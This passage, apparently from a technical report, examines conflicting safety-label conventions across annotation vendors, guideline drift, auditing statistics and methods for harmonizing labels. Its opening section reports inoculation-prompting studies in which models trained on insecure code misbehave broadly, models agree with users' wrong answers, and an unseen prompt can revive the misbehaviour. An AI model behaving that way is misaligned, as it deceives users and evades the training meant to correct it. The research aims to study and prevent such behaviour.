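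Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on something closer to a labelling convention. They trained a Llama model to predict sentiment scores for restaurant reviews, using data filtered so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had high scores and all others had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. An instruction to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance, used only in training, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong feature did much worse. To use the method on a vendor's labels, a developer therefore needs a fairly exact description of the vendor's unwanted convention.

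The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test on models that agreed with users' wrong answers, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually worked better if they already drew out the unwanted behaviour before training, so developers can compare candidate instructions this way. But this comparison isn't always possible. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to draw out harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests.

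A developer may not know which labels follow the unwanted convention. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they included the instructions with clean data, although one model became worse at following instructions in general. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), examples that contain the unwanted behaviour get the usual instruction, while clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions not to show the behaviour. With two vendors, a developer would mark each vendor's data with its own kind of prompt.

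An inoculated model can still show the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave much more widely, and used an instruction to prevent this. The models behaved far better by default, but a prompt that hadn't appeared in training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the wider misbehaviour. An assistant inoculated against Team B's rule might similarly return to it when a user's wording resembles the training instruction. Both groups also fine-tuned language models on example answers, so we don't yet know how well the method works for a reward model trained on preference labels.

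### Choosing the mark in deployment

A parent's question doesn't come marked with a team or a rule, so someone has to choose the mark. Each test sentence used by He and colleagues came from a corpus with a known standard, so they didn't face this choice. A developer could apply one rule to everyone or choose the rule by product. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of content about dating, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for users under 18.

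The developer could also choose how much weight to give each team. Xu and Jurgens describe Jury Learning, a 2022 system that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the developer decide who sits on the "jury". With equal numbers of jurors from Teams A and B, F and C would tie, even though Team A supplied 60% of the labels. The size of each vendor's contract would no longer determine the result, but the developer would have to justify the jury's make-up and find a way to break the tie. Xu and Jurgens point out that choosing whose perspectives to preserve is both a technical question and a question of values.

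Letting a model infer the mark from the prompt would avoid the decision, but the answer could then depend on source cues again, such as the name a parent uses for the drug.

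## Detecting guideline drift and differences between teams

A mark that names a team or a rule becomes misleading if the team's convention changes. Guideline drift is a change over time in the rule that annotators apply. A developer may first notice it in the flag rate, the share of items that a team labels as unsafe. Suppose Team B flagged 10% of responses in March and 16% in June. Several changes could explain the rise:

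- The developer revised the instructions, perhaps to forbid specific doses for adults as well as children.
- The instructions stayed the same, but the team began to read them differently. A new team leader might decide that "one or two spoonfuls" is a specific dose.
- The developer sent different items. A flu outbreak, for example, could bring more questions about fever medicine.

Guideline drift occurs when the labelling instructions change or when annotators begin to interpret them differently. A change in the items being labelled isn't guideline drift, but it can affect the flag rate in the same way.

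When violations are rare, even a tiny change in reading can look like a large change in content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels a daily sample of posts. They relate the measured violation rate to the true rate θ by

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

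where r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of permitted content that it flags by mistake. Suppose θ is 0.1% and r is 90%. With no false flags, the measured rate is 0.09%. If the labeller starts to flag one permitted post in every thousand, the measured rate rises to 0.19%, although the posts haven't changed. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same posts and sent the most influential ones to experts.

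### Instructions that changed during a project

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reposts a Guardian investigation in which a worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products, said that the guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. She worked on projects including Gemini and AI Overviews, choosing the response that best followed the guidelines and rating any violations. One worker's account can't show how much the labels changed as a result.

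In December 2024, Android Authority described a TechCrunch report on an earlier change at the same contractor, this time to the instructions for rating Gemini. Under the old rule, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new one, they were not to skip prompts that "require specialized domain knowledge". This changed both the instructions and the expertise of the people labelling technical prompts, so a before-and-after comparison of labels couldn't separate the two effects.

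Smaller projects also revise their guidelines during annotation. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a dataset for detecting mental health crises, had no category for child abuse or endangerment until annotators recommended one after the second round. Agreement was satisfactory by the fourth round, and from then on the project used one annotator per item. Two more experts joined after the guideline had stabilised. The project trained its annotators on difficult cases compiled from earlier rounds, but with only one label per item, nobody can compare how new and old annotators applied the guideline to the same item.

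### Testing two teams on shared items

The most direct way to compare two teams is to have both label the same items.

1. The auditor draws items at random from those awaiting labels and mixes them into each team's ordinary work.
2. Each team labels them without seeing the other's answers. Many annotators on each team should take part, because otherwise the audit compares a few individuals.
3. The auditor counts the items that only Team A flagged (b) and those that only Team B flagged (c).
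4. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, checks whether the disagreements lean one way:

   z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

   A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The number of items needed depends on d, the share of items on which the teams disagree, and g, the difference between their flag rates:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size g (80% power). If the teams disagree on 20% of items and their flag rates differ by 5 percentage points, the auditor needs about 625 shared items. These should produce about 125 disagreements, 78 in one direction and 47 in the other. A split of 74 to 51 would be just uneven enough to be significant.

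| Disagreement | Difference in flag rates | Shared items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | about 155 |
| 20% | 5 points | about 625 |
| 20% | 2 points | about 3,920 |
| 10% | 5 points | about 310 |

Two teams can label far fewer items if they both label the same ones. If they labelled separate random samples and flagged 30% and 35% of them, each team would need about 1,375 items to detect the difference with the same power.

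A team's lean toward one label doesn't prove that its rules differ, however. Suppose 80% of items are safe, Team A makes no mistakes, and Team B mislabels a random 5%. Team B will wrongly flag 4% of all items and miss violations on 1%, so it will look stricter even though both teams follow the same rules. Having two annotators on each team label some of the same items would help reveal this, since careless annotators also disagree with one another.

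Even if the disagreements don't lean in one direction overall, the rules may still differ, because conflicts over different topics can cancel out. The auditor can check for this by grouping the disagreements by topic and direction. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) does something similar with disease labels in medical text. It counts "specific disease" mislabelled as "disease class" separately from the reverse, then works on the most frequent mismatch type first. An auditor who tests many groups needs a stricter significance threshold, because some groups will lean by chance.

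Random samples also contain few rare items. If 1% of prompts are about children's medicine, a sample of 625 will include only about six of them. To find rare violations, Dobi and colleagues sample posts with high risk scores more often, then weight the results to correct for it. In three policy areas, this multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11. An auditor could oversample medicine prompts in the same way.

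For preference labels, the auditor has to choose a meaningful direction to test, such as preferring the fuller response over the more cautious one. A lean in that direction shows that one team favours fuller answers, but not which team is following the guideline. If both teams ignore the same rule, as most of Cisco's annotators did with piracy, the auditor will find no conflict.

### Relabelling a frozen set

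A developer can detect drift by having annotators relabel a fixed group of items, called a frozen set, at intervals. Because the items stay the same, new content can't explain any change in the labels.

Small changes in agreement are easy to overinterpret. Suppose kappa between a team's labels and the reference labels falls from 0.61 to 0.53. If 30% of the labels in each set are "unsafe", raw agreement has fallen from about 84% to 80%. In a frozen set of 200 items, that is only about seven more disagreements, which could easily be chance. Kappa also doesn't show whether the team now marks more or fewer items unsafe, so the developer should run McNemar's test on the team's old and new labels.

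A frozen set can distinguish between all three explanations for Team B's rise from 10% to 16% if the developer has also kept the old guideline. The figures are invented.

| Items | Guideline | When labelled | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Old | March | 10% |
| March | Old | June | 12% |
| March | New | June | 13% |
| June | New | June | 16% |

Each row changes one thing. The team's reading of the old guideline accounts for 2 points of the rise, the revised instructions for 1 and the new items for 3. The split could differ if the developer made the changes in another order, because a revision may matter more for some items than for others. Annotators who have learned the new guideline may find it hard to go back to the old one, so the developer should assign some annotators to each version before the change takes effect.

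Drift is easier to detect when the annotator is a language model, provided the developer has kept the old prompt and can still run the old model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that choices such as the prompt's wording and the model can shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points on labelling tasks from business research. It recommends repeating annotation with several prompts, several models and several samples from the same setup. Dobi and colleagues store the policy, prompt and model version with every run and fix the model version when they can.

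A frozen set becomes less useful as it ages because annotators may remember the items, and because it can't show how they treat kinds of requests that appeared after it was made. Dobi and colleagues periodically refresh the expert-labelled sets they use to check their labeller, and also send a random sample of current posts to human reviewers. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, they can typically detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5% of a policy's average violation rate, at 80% power and 5% significance, but will often miss smaller changes.

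### Hidden repeats

A check that takes less work is to show annotators some of their earlier items again without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two annotators labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers.

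One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. The repeats showed little sign of drift, since few labels changed to or from "annoying" and McNemar's test showed no significant shift in either direction for either annotator.

However, the second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. The repeated items were poorly suited to detecting this change because each appeared in the same batch as its original. A developer who suspects a change between March and June has to have March items labelled again in June.

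The evidence for drift is only suggestive, since the trend over the annotator's whole labelling order wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07). The annotators were also reporting a personal reaction, and people applying a detailed safety guideline would probably be more consistent.

The mix of items can affect how people label. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 papers in the second batch because earlier research had found that how common a category is in a sample can change how readily people apply it. If a vendor starts to receive mostly dangerous prompts, its annotators may judge a mild one differently even though their instructions haven't changed.

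Like other consistency checks, hidden repeats can't reveal a stable difference between teams.

### Golden questions

Golden questions are items with known answers that a developer mixes into ordinary work to check whether annotators are paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like normal items. To find candidates, they choose the pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident 10%.

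They then tested 90 annotators recruited online. Some checks were golden questions selected in this way, and others contained an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered every check correctly were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the golden questions, so these identified careful annotators better.

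Annotators can adapt to such a test, especially if their pay depends on it. Liu and colleagues show that people who want to save effort will work just hard enough to be likely to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, much more slowly than if effort were fixed. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

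Golden questions are a poor test for conflicting conventions because developers tend to choose items that people agree on. In the medicine example, a choice between the cautious answer and the refusal would make a good golden question, since both teams prefer the cautious answer. A choice between the full answer and the cautious one would make a poor golden question because the teams disagree. If the developer used it and set the full answer as correct, every careful annotator on Team B would fail. The test would appear to measure attention but would in fact enforce Team A's rule.

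### Versioned guidelines and relabelled data

A developer can limit the damage from a revision by numbering each version of the guideline and relabelling earlier items. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of results reported in clinical trials, did this. Its annotators developed the first version on batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts, then used it for another 360. After three updates led to version 2, the project revised the labels on 500 abstracts to match and labelled 140 new ones. One update clarified how to label "or" in phrases such as "grade 3 or worse".

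Relabelling makes a dataset consistent, but it can destroy the evidence of drift. For *PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about prion diseases, two annotators separately labelled 247 training abstracts while the guideline was still changing. They then both labelled another 70, settled their disagreements and applied the decisions to the training data. If a project like this replaces the old labels without saving them, nobody can measure how much each revision changed or whether it affected one annotator more than the other. Keeping both sets of labels, each with its version number, avoids this problem.

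Relabelling everything is expensive for a developer with hundreds of thousands of labels, so the developer can first relabel a random sample to estimate how many labels a guideline revision changes, and in which direction. Version numbers only track changes to the written rule, so they can't show when a team interprets the same sentence differently from one month to the next.

### Annotator policy models

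The audits so far can show that labels differ, but not which rule is responsible. Oesterling and colleagues developed annotator policy models to help identify the rule. These small, readable models each imitate one annotator's safety labels.

1. A language model reads a safety dataset and lists words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group similar terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". For BeaverTails, this produced 483 concepts.
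2. A text-embedding model marks which concepts are present in each item, about ten on average. The concepts describe content, such as a mention of a weapon, without judging whether it is harmful.
3. An algorithm fits a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a drug and gives instructions". Another adds up weights for the concepts. Both treat an item as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm.
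4. The researchers compare the models and look for rules or concepts that only one annotator seems to use.

For the DICES cases, they added concepts for behaviour, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question.

They first tested the method on safety labels from five language models and on the original labels of two datasets. The table shows how often the fitted models gave the same label as the source they imitated, on items held back from training.

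| Source of the labels | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 71–83% | 74–80% |
| Original dataset labels | 90–91% | 76–77% |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy above 80% for language models' labels, but only some of the models reached that on BeaverTails, and none did on WildGuardMix. The rule lists also caught only 48–62% of the responses that the language models had labelled unsafe on WildGuardMix.

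These errors matter when comparing annotators. On BeaverTails, the fitted models disagreed with the language models they imitated on 17–29% of items, while pairs of those language models disagreed on only 10–20%. A difference between two sets of fitted rules could therefore come from fitting errors, so an auditor should read the items that produced it before accepting it.

The method did recover a difference that the researchers had introduced deliberately. They instructed GPT-4o to label the same data as "Alice", who considered weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considered drugs safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's were all about weapons. This was an easy case, because the data came from a drugs and weapons category and the two policies differed on whole topics. The dispute between Teams A and B depends on a finer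 detail, whether a child's dose is printed on the packet, and the method could represent it only if someone had included a suitable concept.

Another test checked whether the fitted rules reflected what actually influenced an annotator. The researchers had GPT-4o make small edits to items labelled unsafe, to remove the concepts responsible, and the annotator then labelled the edited text. Many labels changed to "safe", and the fitted model and the annotator agreed on a majority of edited items. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but GPT-4o sometimes made instructions vaguer, which could make them seem safer under almost any rule, and sometimes just added a disclaimer that the text was fictional.

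A developer could also fit one model to a team's labels from March and another to its labels from June. Unlike the shared-item audit, this doesn't strictly require both sets to cover the same items, but shared items are still safer. If Team B never received a prompt about weapons, for example, its model will have no rule about weapons, and the team will look permissive on a subject it has never judged.

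### When the team, date or guideline version is missing

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study of labelling for vehicle sensors, found that requirements can get lost between the client, the quality-control team and the annotators. One participant said that manufacturers' requirements "may not be directly shared with suppliers". The study also found that poor record-keeping prevents companies from tracing errors to their source.

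| Missing record | What the developer can't establish from the old labels |
|---|---|
| Team | Whether a disagreement is between teams or within one |
| Date | When a change happened, or whether it was gradual |
| Guideline version | Whether a change came from new instructions or a new reading of the old ones |

New audits can't fill these gaps. A shared-item audit compares the teams as they work today, and a frozen set detects only changes that happen after it is first labelled. Annotator policy models can't imitate an annotator unless the labels are already grouped by source.

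The developer can still have current annotators relabel a random sample of the old items. If 20% of the labels change, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe", the old labels probably followed a more lenient rule than the current one. But the cause could be one lenient vendor, an early guideline that every vendor followed, or a gradual shift among all annotators. The developer would know roughly how many labels need correcting, but would have to search the whole dataset to find them.

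## Bringing labels under one set of rules

Harmonization makes labels created under different conventions follow one stated rule. An audit can reveal that labels conflict, but the developer still has to choose a rule and make the labels fit it. Developers do this in four main ways, which they often combine.

| Method | What the developer does | In the medicine example |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping categories | Renames or merges the teams' categories | Turns "medical advice" and "dangerous health information" into "health harm" |
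| Relabelling | Keeps the items and replaces their labels | Has annotators judge the full answer (F) again under one team's rule |
| Rewriting the rule | Edits the guideline until it settles the disputed cases | Adds that a dose printed on the packet isn't medical advice |
| Weighting sources | Keeps the labels but counts some more than others | Counts each Team B label as half a Team A label |

Rewriting a rule doesn't change existing labels, so the developer usually has to relabel afterwards. Weighting changes how much each label counts but not the label itself, so it's harmonization only in a loose sense.

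### Why renaming categories isn't enough

Mapping is the cheapest method because nobody has to read the items again. It works when one category fits entirely inside another. For example, a developer can safely merge "hate speech" and "discrimination" into a broader category, since every item in either category also belongs in the broader one.

Mapping old labels to new ones fails when the new rule splits an old category. Insulting people for their profession can count as harassment under OpenAI's definition, but AILuminate allows it. Suppose a vendor working from OpenAI's definition labelled 100 responses as harassment, and 30 of them only insult dentists for their profession. A developer who wants to follow AILuminate has to treat all 100 alike, because the label doesn't record who the target was. Keeping them as violations gets 30 wrong, and marking them safe gets 70 wrong. To label them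 correctly, someone has to reread the responses.

Converting in the other direction is even harder. A vendor working from AILuminate would have marked the insults to dentists as safe, the same label given to every harmless response in the dataset, so renaming the labels could not separate the two.

### Relabelling nine safety datasets

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, faced this problem when they combined nine safety datasets to test guardrails (safety classifiers). The datasets used different names for similar violations, and some, such as ToxicChat, recorded only whether an item was safe. The researchers merged overlapping categories to get 19, then merged some that often occurred together to get 15. They didn't translate the old labels directly into these categories because, they write, this "introduces mismatch and noise". Instead, they relabelled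 all 32,460 items:

1. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each labelled every item as safe or unsafe and listed the categories that unsafe items violated.
2. If all three gave exactly the same answer, the researchers accepted it. This settled 20,133 items, or 62%.
3. People decided the other 12,327, using written definitions and examples from the original datasets.

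About 35% of the unsafe items violate more than one category, so the models could all label an item unsafe and still differ on a secondary category. The share of items sent to people, 38%, therefore probably overstates how often the models disagreed about whether an item was safe.

A data company supplied the annotators, a stable team of 20 to 30 people who had passed a qualifying exam. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations, and daily checks followed to catch drift. Mo and colleagues call the result "human-annotated", but models alone decided most of the labels. The researchers describe no human check of the items the models agreed on.

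Putting the labels under one taxonomy didn't make the sources interchangeable. The researchers trained guardrails on data from seven of the datasets, then tested them on new items from those seven and on the other two datasets. Llama Guard 3's F1 score for identifying categories was 70.4% on the seven familiar datasets and 46.4% on the two unfamiliar ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell from 71.8% to 23.1%. The unfamiliar datasets may have been harder, but developers shouldn't expect consistent labels to remove the differences between the sources' prompts.

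### Using disagreement to rewrite the rule

Relabelling works only if the chosen rule settles the disputed cases. Berlin and Swanda developed a way to write such rules at Cisco. The company had defined harassment in three places: a short public description, a workbook of rulings for annotators, and a prompt inside its classification software. These contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Staff debated each contradiction, recorded a ruling and combined everything into one "constitution" of more than 300 lines. It sets out what a violation requires and what falls just outside the category, and gives worked examples.

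They then look for gaps in the document:

1. Models from different companies label the same conversations, typically 200 to 300 per category, using the constitution.
2. When the models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the document and drafts an edit.
3. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit.
4. The models label the conversations again, to check that the edit solved the problem without creating others.

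Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement among the models as a sign that the document is incomplete. They leave people to decide what the category should mean instead of having the models vote.

The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, so it missed 17 HarmBench requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. After a series of narrow edits, the F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.65, but the constitution still missed 48% of the harassment cases, down from 65%.

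Separate labels for intent and content also resolve some conflicts. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the assistant refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. Two teams may disagree about whether to call this conversation "unsafe" because one is judging the intent and the other the content.

### How much more consistent the labels became

Berlin and Swanda compared three human annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) on 392 HarmBench requests. All six used the same constitutions. The table shows how many requests per 1,000 did not get a unanimous label for intent.

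| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The difference for harassment is about two requests out of 392. For non-violent crime it is much larger, with people disagreeing on about 118 requests and the models on 33, but that category includes roughly 100 piracy requests that only one of Cisco's four annotators flagged. If that annotator was among the three in this comparison, piracy could explain most of the human disagreement, and people may have agreed about as often as the models on everything else. Models still have an advantage because a developer can give them a revised rulebook without retraining a workforce.

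The largest improvement comes from another test, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Six models labelled the conversations twice, once using a paragraph-length definition and once using the constitution. GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution, a 57-fold reduction. This was the best result among 30 comparisons, and the smallest reduction was about 1.5-fold, for Gemini 3.1 and hateful content. The 57-fold figure is also imprecise, because the 0.4 has a margin of error of 0.3.

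Some of the improvement probably comes from flagging less. The harassment constitution includes the instruction "Only flag when all required elements are unambiguously present", and as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under it. A rule that never flagged anything would eliminate disagreement, so a developer should also check which violations a revised rule no longer catches.

Both authors work for Cisco's AI security business, which has a commercial interest in this kind of labelling. They haven't released the constitutions, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test with the same rules.

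### Reversing labels on LMArena

More consistent labels are useful only if they improve the models trained on them. Movva and colleagues tested this on LMArena, whose voters tend to reject even justified refusals. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the comparisons where their refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal counted as the better response. This was a small fraction of the data, since the two releases they used had about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

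They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on the original and altered labels and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On its safety questions, the model trained on the original labels chose the correct response only 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is this gain in percentage points, which made the score about five times as high.

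Scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. The experiment found no clear loss of general performance, though it could have missed a small one. The improved model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions.

This form of relabelling takes unusually little work because nobody has to judge each item again. But the feature has to pick out the right items. A developer who reversed many more labels might include unjustified refusals and teach the reward model to favour those too.

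The same correction affects evaluation, because LMArena's votes also determine Elo scores, a chess-style rating used to rank chatbots. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A developer who relabels training data under a new rule but evaluates with the old votes would penalize a model for following that rule.

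### Weighting labels towards a target

A developer who can't relabel everything can give more weight to the labels that fit the chosen standard. In the medicine example, Team A's labels need a two-thirds share of the total weight for the full answer to rank first. They reach that share if each Team B label counts for less than three-quarters of a Team A label.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, developed a way to learn a separate weight for each label. The developer supplies a large mixed dataset and a small, carefully labelled target set. The training loss becomes

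weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of label i. All the weights start at 1. After part of the training, the method calculates how a slight increase in each weight would have changed the model's loss on the target set. It raises the weights of labels that help and lowers the others, but never below zero, then continues training with the new weights. The calculation has to trace the effect of each label through many training steps, which makes it expensive.

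The researchers also trained a simple formula that predicts a label's weight from a numerical representation of the prompt and responses, which makes it possible to weight new data without repeating the full calculation. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

In their main test, they trained a reward model on 155,577 votes from LMArena users, with science, mathematics and coding preferences as the target. Many of the target labels came from the specialist annotators behind HelpSteer3. Weighting lowered the loss on separate test pairs from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Random guessing would give 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little that applied to the target. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the preferred response rose from about 52% to 57%.

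Two other experiments more closely resemble the problem of conflicting sources. When the researchers added votes that LMArena had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs, weighting restored the lost performance in almost every case. They also combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with human voters on only 68% of comparisons. The mixture did worse than the human labels alone when both sources had equal weight, but better than either source alone when the weights were learned.

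These results don't show how much of the benefit came from resolving conflicts between conventions. With a science target, the method can improve simply by giving more weight to science prompts, whoever labelled them. Weighting also can't correct a label as Movva and colleagues did, because even a weight of zero only removes it. And the target set acts as an unwritten guideline. If specialists from one vendor labelled it, the method will favour labels that match their habits, including habits that the developer never noticed. (Several of the researchers work for Arena, the company that collected the votes.)

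### When models agree because they share a bias

Cisco's workflow and the one used by Mo and colleagues both rely on agreement between models, but models may agree because they learned the same mistake. If three models each mislabel 5% of items independently, all three will be wrong on about one item in 8,000. If their errors have a common cause, all three could be wrong on as many as one in 20.

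The usual answer is to choose models from different companies, as both teams did. Berlin and Swanda concede that models of the same generation may still share biases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this by examining how models and people prioritise conflicting principles. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from three different companies, had broadly similar priorities. They tended to put support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. Similar priorities aren't necessarily wrong, and these models are now old, but using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent judgements.

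A better safeguard is to have people relabel a random sample of the items on which the models agree. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate among all such items is probably below 1%. Sending people only the disputed items, as Mo and colleagues did, can't reveal mistakes that the models share.

### When one rule erases legitimate differences

Harmonization can also cause reasonable preferences to be treated as errors. In Community Alignment, the preference dataset from five countries, annotators on average strongly disliked responses written in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A rule that lists are better would mark those annotators' labels as wrong whenever they chose paragraphs.

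A developer can harmonize labels only where it needs a single standard, such as a ban on instructions for violence, and let other preferences vary. Movva and colleagues tried this with formatting. They adjusted a model's predictions to each annotator's taste for paragraphs or lists and kept everything else the same, including its predictions about political content. With 16 conversations per annotator, this slightly improved the model's predictions of that annotator's other choices. A developer can also keep several rules in one model by marking which rule each label follows, or at least save the original labels so that a later team can undo the harmonization.

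The reply is less convincing for safety rules that affect groups differently. A stricter rule about medicine doses mainly affects parents who can't reach a pharmacist, and keeping Team A's old labels doesn't help those parents when they need an answer.

### What written rules leave open

A developer who wants one rule for everyone still can't write down every decision in advance. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom this leaves "alignment discretion". They took 21 principles from a public consultation that Anthropic had run and used GPT-4o to judge which of two responses better followed each one. On HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, at least two principles favoured opposite responses in 15–20% of pairs. The medicine example would be such a pair, because "be helpful" favours the full answer and "refer to experts" favours the cautious one, so two teams that accept both principles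 could still give opposite labels.

In other pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, but human annotators still chose the other response in 28.9% of these cases on HH-RLHF and in 14–20% on PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether the label concerned safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh because the researchers chose the principles afterwards and the annotators hadn't agreed to follow them. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have misread some principles. The figures are better evidence that a later rulebook won't match old labels than that the annotators were careless.

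More precise wording can reduce discretion. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

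The researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. First, they told the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was usually highest when the models had no such instruction, although the best instruction varied from rule to rule. Second, they had a model rewrite the rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when every reading gives the same verdict and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. Changing "discourage and oppose torture" to "not promote or condone torture", in a rule that also covered slavery and cruelty, lowered the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

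But the edit changes what the rule requires. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it clearly passes only the rewritten rule. (The paper's text describes this edit in the opposite direction from its list of revisions.) Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions found no substantial change in meaning. Still, He and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended. They also measured the improvement with one model applying 12 styles of interpretation, so it may be smaller for annotators from different companies.

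Cisco's constitutions are much longer rulebooks, but they also left some discretion. Three leading models produced 191 disagreements on the WildChat conversations, and most of those checked in a random sample were ambiguous. When a user asked how people smoke meth, GPT-5.4 classified the question as a request for help with drug use, while Opus 4.6 classified it as a request for information. The constitution treats "How do people pirate software?" as informational, but doesn't settle whether the same reasoning applies to a more dangerous activity. Each constitution also states how cautious labellers should be about flagging, but Berlin and Swanda found that models interpret even that instruction differently. People could settle the ambiguous cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.
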